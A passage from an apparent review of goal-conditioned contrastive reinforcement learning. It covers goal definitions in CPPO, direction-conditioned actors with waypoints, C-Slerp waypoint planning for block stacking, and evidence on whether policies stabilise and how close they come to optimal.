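CPPO needs no reward function, but someone still has to define the goal, and that definition can include a lot of guidance. In the Navix task with a locked door, the goal is a progress score based on the distances from the key to the door and from the agent to the goal. In SMAX, the goal is a total enemy health of zero. Osman and colleagues tried several goals and several rewards on one Connector task and one SMAX task. Performance varied much less with the choice of goal than with the choice of reward, and even coarse goals worked reasonably well.

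### What still holds the loop back

Two papers from October 2026 change other parts of the loop, and their gains help show where the standard version falls short.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* changes what the actor receives as its goal. A standard actor receives the goal's coordinates, and the straight line to them may pass through a wall. The new actor receives the vector from the current state to the goal in the critic's representation space, whose direction and length can reflect the route around the wall. During data collection, the full method also replaces the final goal with a waypoint, chosen every 25 time steps from previously visited states whose vectors align well with the goal's.

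The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Standard | Direction, final goal | Direction, waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes a cylinder, easy | 4.4 | 74.2 | 55.4 |
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 40.8 | 46.2 | 55.0 |
| Ant moves a block out of the way | 45.6 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
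| Ant pushes a ball | 22.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |

On the cylinder task, all three versions train the critic with the same objective, so most of the gain must come from the actor's input and the better data that result from it. A standard actor enlarged to have as many weights as the new one reached only 4.7%. A critic can thus contain useful information that the actor does not turn into good actions. This is the improvement error in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's bound.

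Waypoints help most when the agent rarely reaches the goal early in training. With them, all 45 training runs across the nine tasks reached the goal, compared with 38 of 45 when the direction-conditioned actor headed straight for it. Waypoints can also hinder the agent, as with the ball. In an open room where every goal lies straight ahead, they lowered the average success rate during training from 0.97 to 0.87.

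One small experiment in this paper comes close to testing a single improvement step. It froze a critic after 50 million time steps of standard training in the big ant maze, then trained a new direction-conditioned actor against it for another 25 million. The new actor reached the goal in 23.0% of episodes, compared with 22.3% when the part of the critic that represents states and actions could keep learning. Re-evaluating the policy therefore brought no visible benefit, but each version was run only once.

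The hyperspherical study plans several waypoints at once. Its method, C-Slerp, learns a rotation R that relates a state's vector to that of a typical future state. To judge whether a goal is n such jumps away, it computes

ψ(s)·Rⁿψ(g)

and favours the n with the highest score. It then spaces waypoints evenly along the arc between ψ(s) and Rⁿψ(g), rotates each one back into place, and sends the actor towards the farthest one that the critic rates as reachable. It plans again every ten time steps.

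C-Slerp learned to build towers of eight cubes when it could push the cubes directly, and towers of five with a gripper. None of the five methods it was compared with ever built the five-cube tower with a gripper. Standard contrastive reinforcement learning did about as well as C-Slerp on towers of two cubes, but worse as the towers got taller.

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 or 0.999 did not close the gap, although it gives the critic more examples of distant goals. At 0.99, fewer than 2% of look-ahead times exceed 400 time steps. Versions of C-Slerp with no waypoints or a fixed number of them made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Training the critic on more distant goals is evidently not enough if the actor cannot yet reach the states it would learn more from.

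### Does learning settle?

Most of these studies report learning curves or average scores near the end of training. Wang and colleagues, for example, average the last five evaluations. Such results can show that performance is still rising, but they are weak evidence of whether individual policies have stopped changing. The direction-conditioned study is more detailed, reporting scores at several points in training and a measure of how long success lasts.

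In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, standard contrastive reinforcement learning lost what it had learned. Its average success rate fell from 9.8% after 10 million time steps to 7.0% after 25 million, 3.0% after 50 million, and zero after 75 and 100 million. The early averages are uncertain, but all five runs reached at least 1% at some point and all five ended at zero.

The study does not identify the cause. The Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis bound allows such a decline, but the decline isn't inevitable. In Wang and colleagues' version of this maze, 64-layer networks still spent 159 of 1,000 time steps near the goal at the end of training.

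A preliminary analysis with three runs per task measured how often an agent's success rate fell back below a threshold in the ten evaluations after first reaching it. For standard contrastive reinforcement learning, the median share of evaluations below the threshold was 10% for a threshold of 5% success and 20% for a threshold of 10%. For the direction-conditioned version with waypoints, both medians were zero. This is evidence that the direction-conditioned version performs more steadily over a short period, but it doesn't show that the method converges.

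Other runs had not finished learning. On a harder version of the cylinder task, the standard method's average success rate rose from 2.0% after 50 million time steps to 28.8% after 100 million. The final rates in the five runs were 0.4%, 1.2%, 39.5%, 48.8% and 53.9%, so a success rate that stays flat early in training can still rise sharply later, though only in some runs.

### How far from optimal?

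A policy is suboptimal if another policy does better on the same task and measure. The 4-layer policies of Wang and colleagues were therefore all suboptimal, as was the standard policy that pushed the cylinder to its goal in 4.4% of episodes. The policies that outperformed them may also be suboptimal.

The usual measures make optimality hard to judge. If any visit to the goal counts as success, an agent can get a perfect score even if it takes long detours or doesn't stop at the goal. Time near the goal is closer to the objective in the theory, which rewards arriving early and staying. But even a perfect agent needs time to get there, and nobody has reported the best possible score for these tasks, so the humanoid's 649 time steps near the goal out of 1,000 could be close to the limit or well short of it.

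The direction-conditioned study calculated the shortest routes in a small U-shaped maze, but used them to assess the critic's representation, not the actor's travel times. It looked at pairs of places where heading straight for the goal is the wrong first move. Moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first move for 64.7% of these pairs with standard training and 70.9% with the new method. Both methods had average success rates of about 0.85 over training in this maze, so agents can reach most goals even when the critic's representation of the routes is often wrong.
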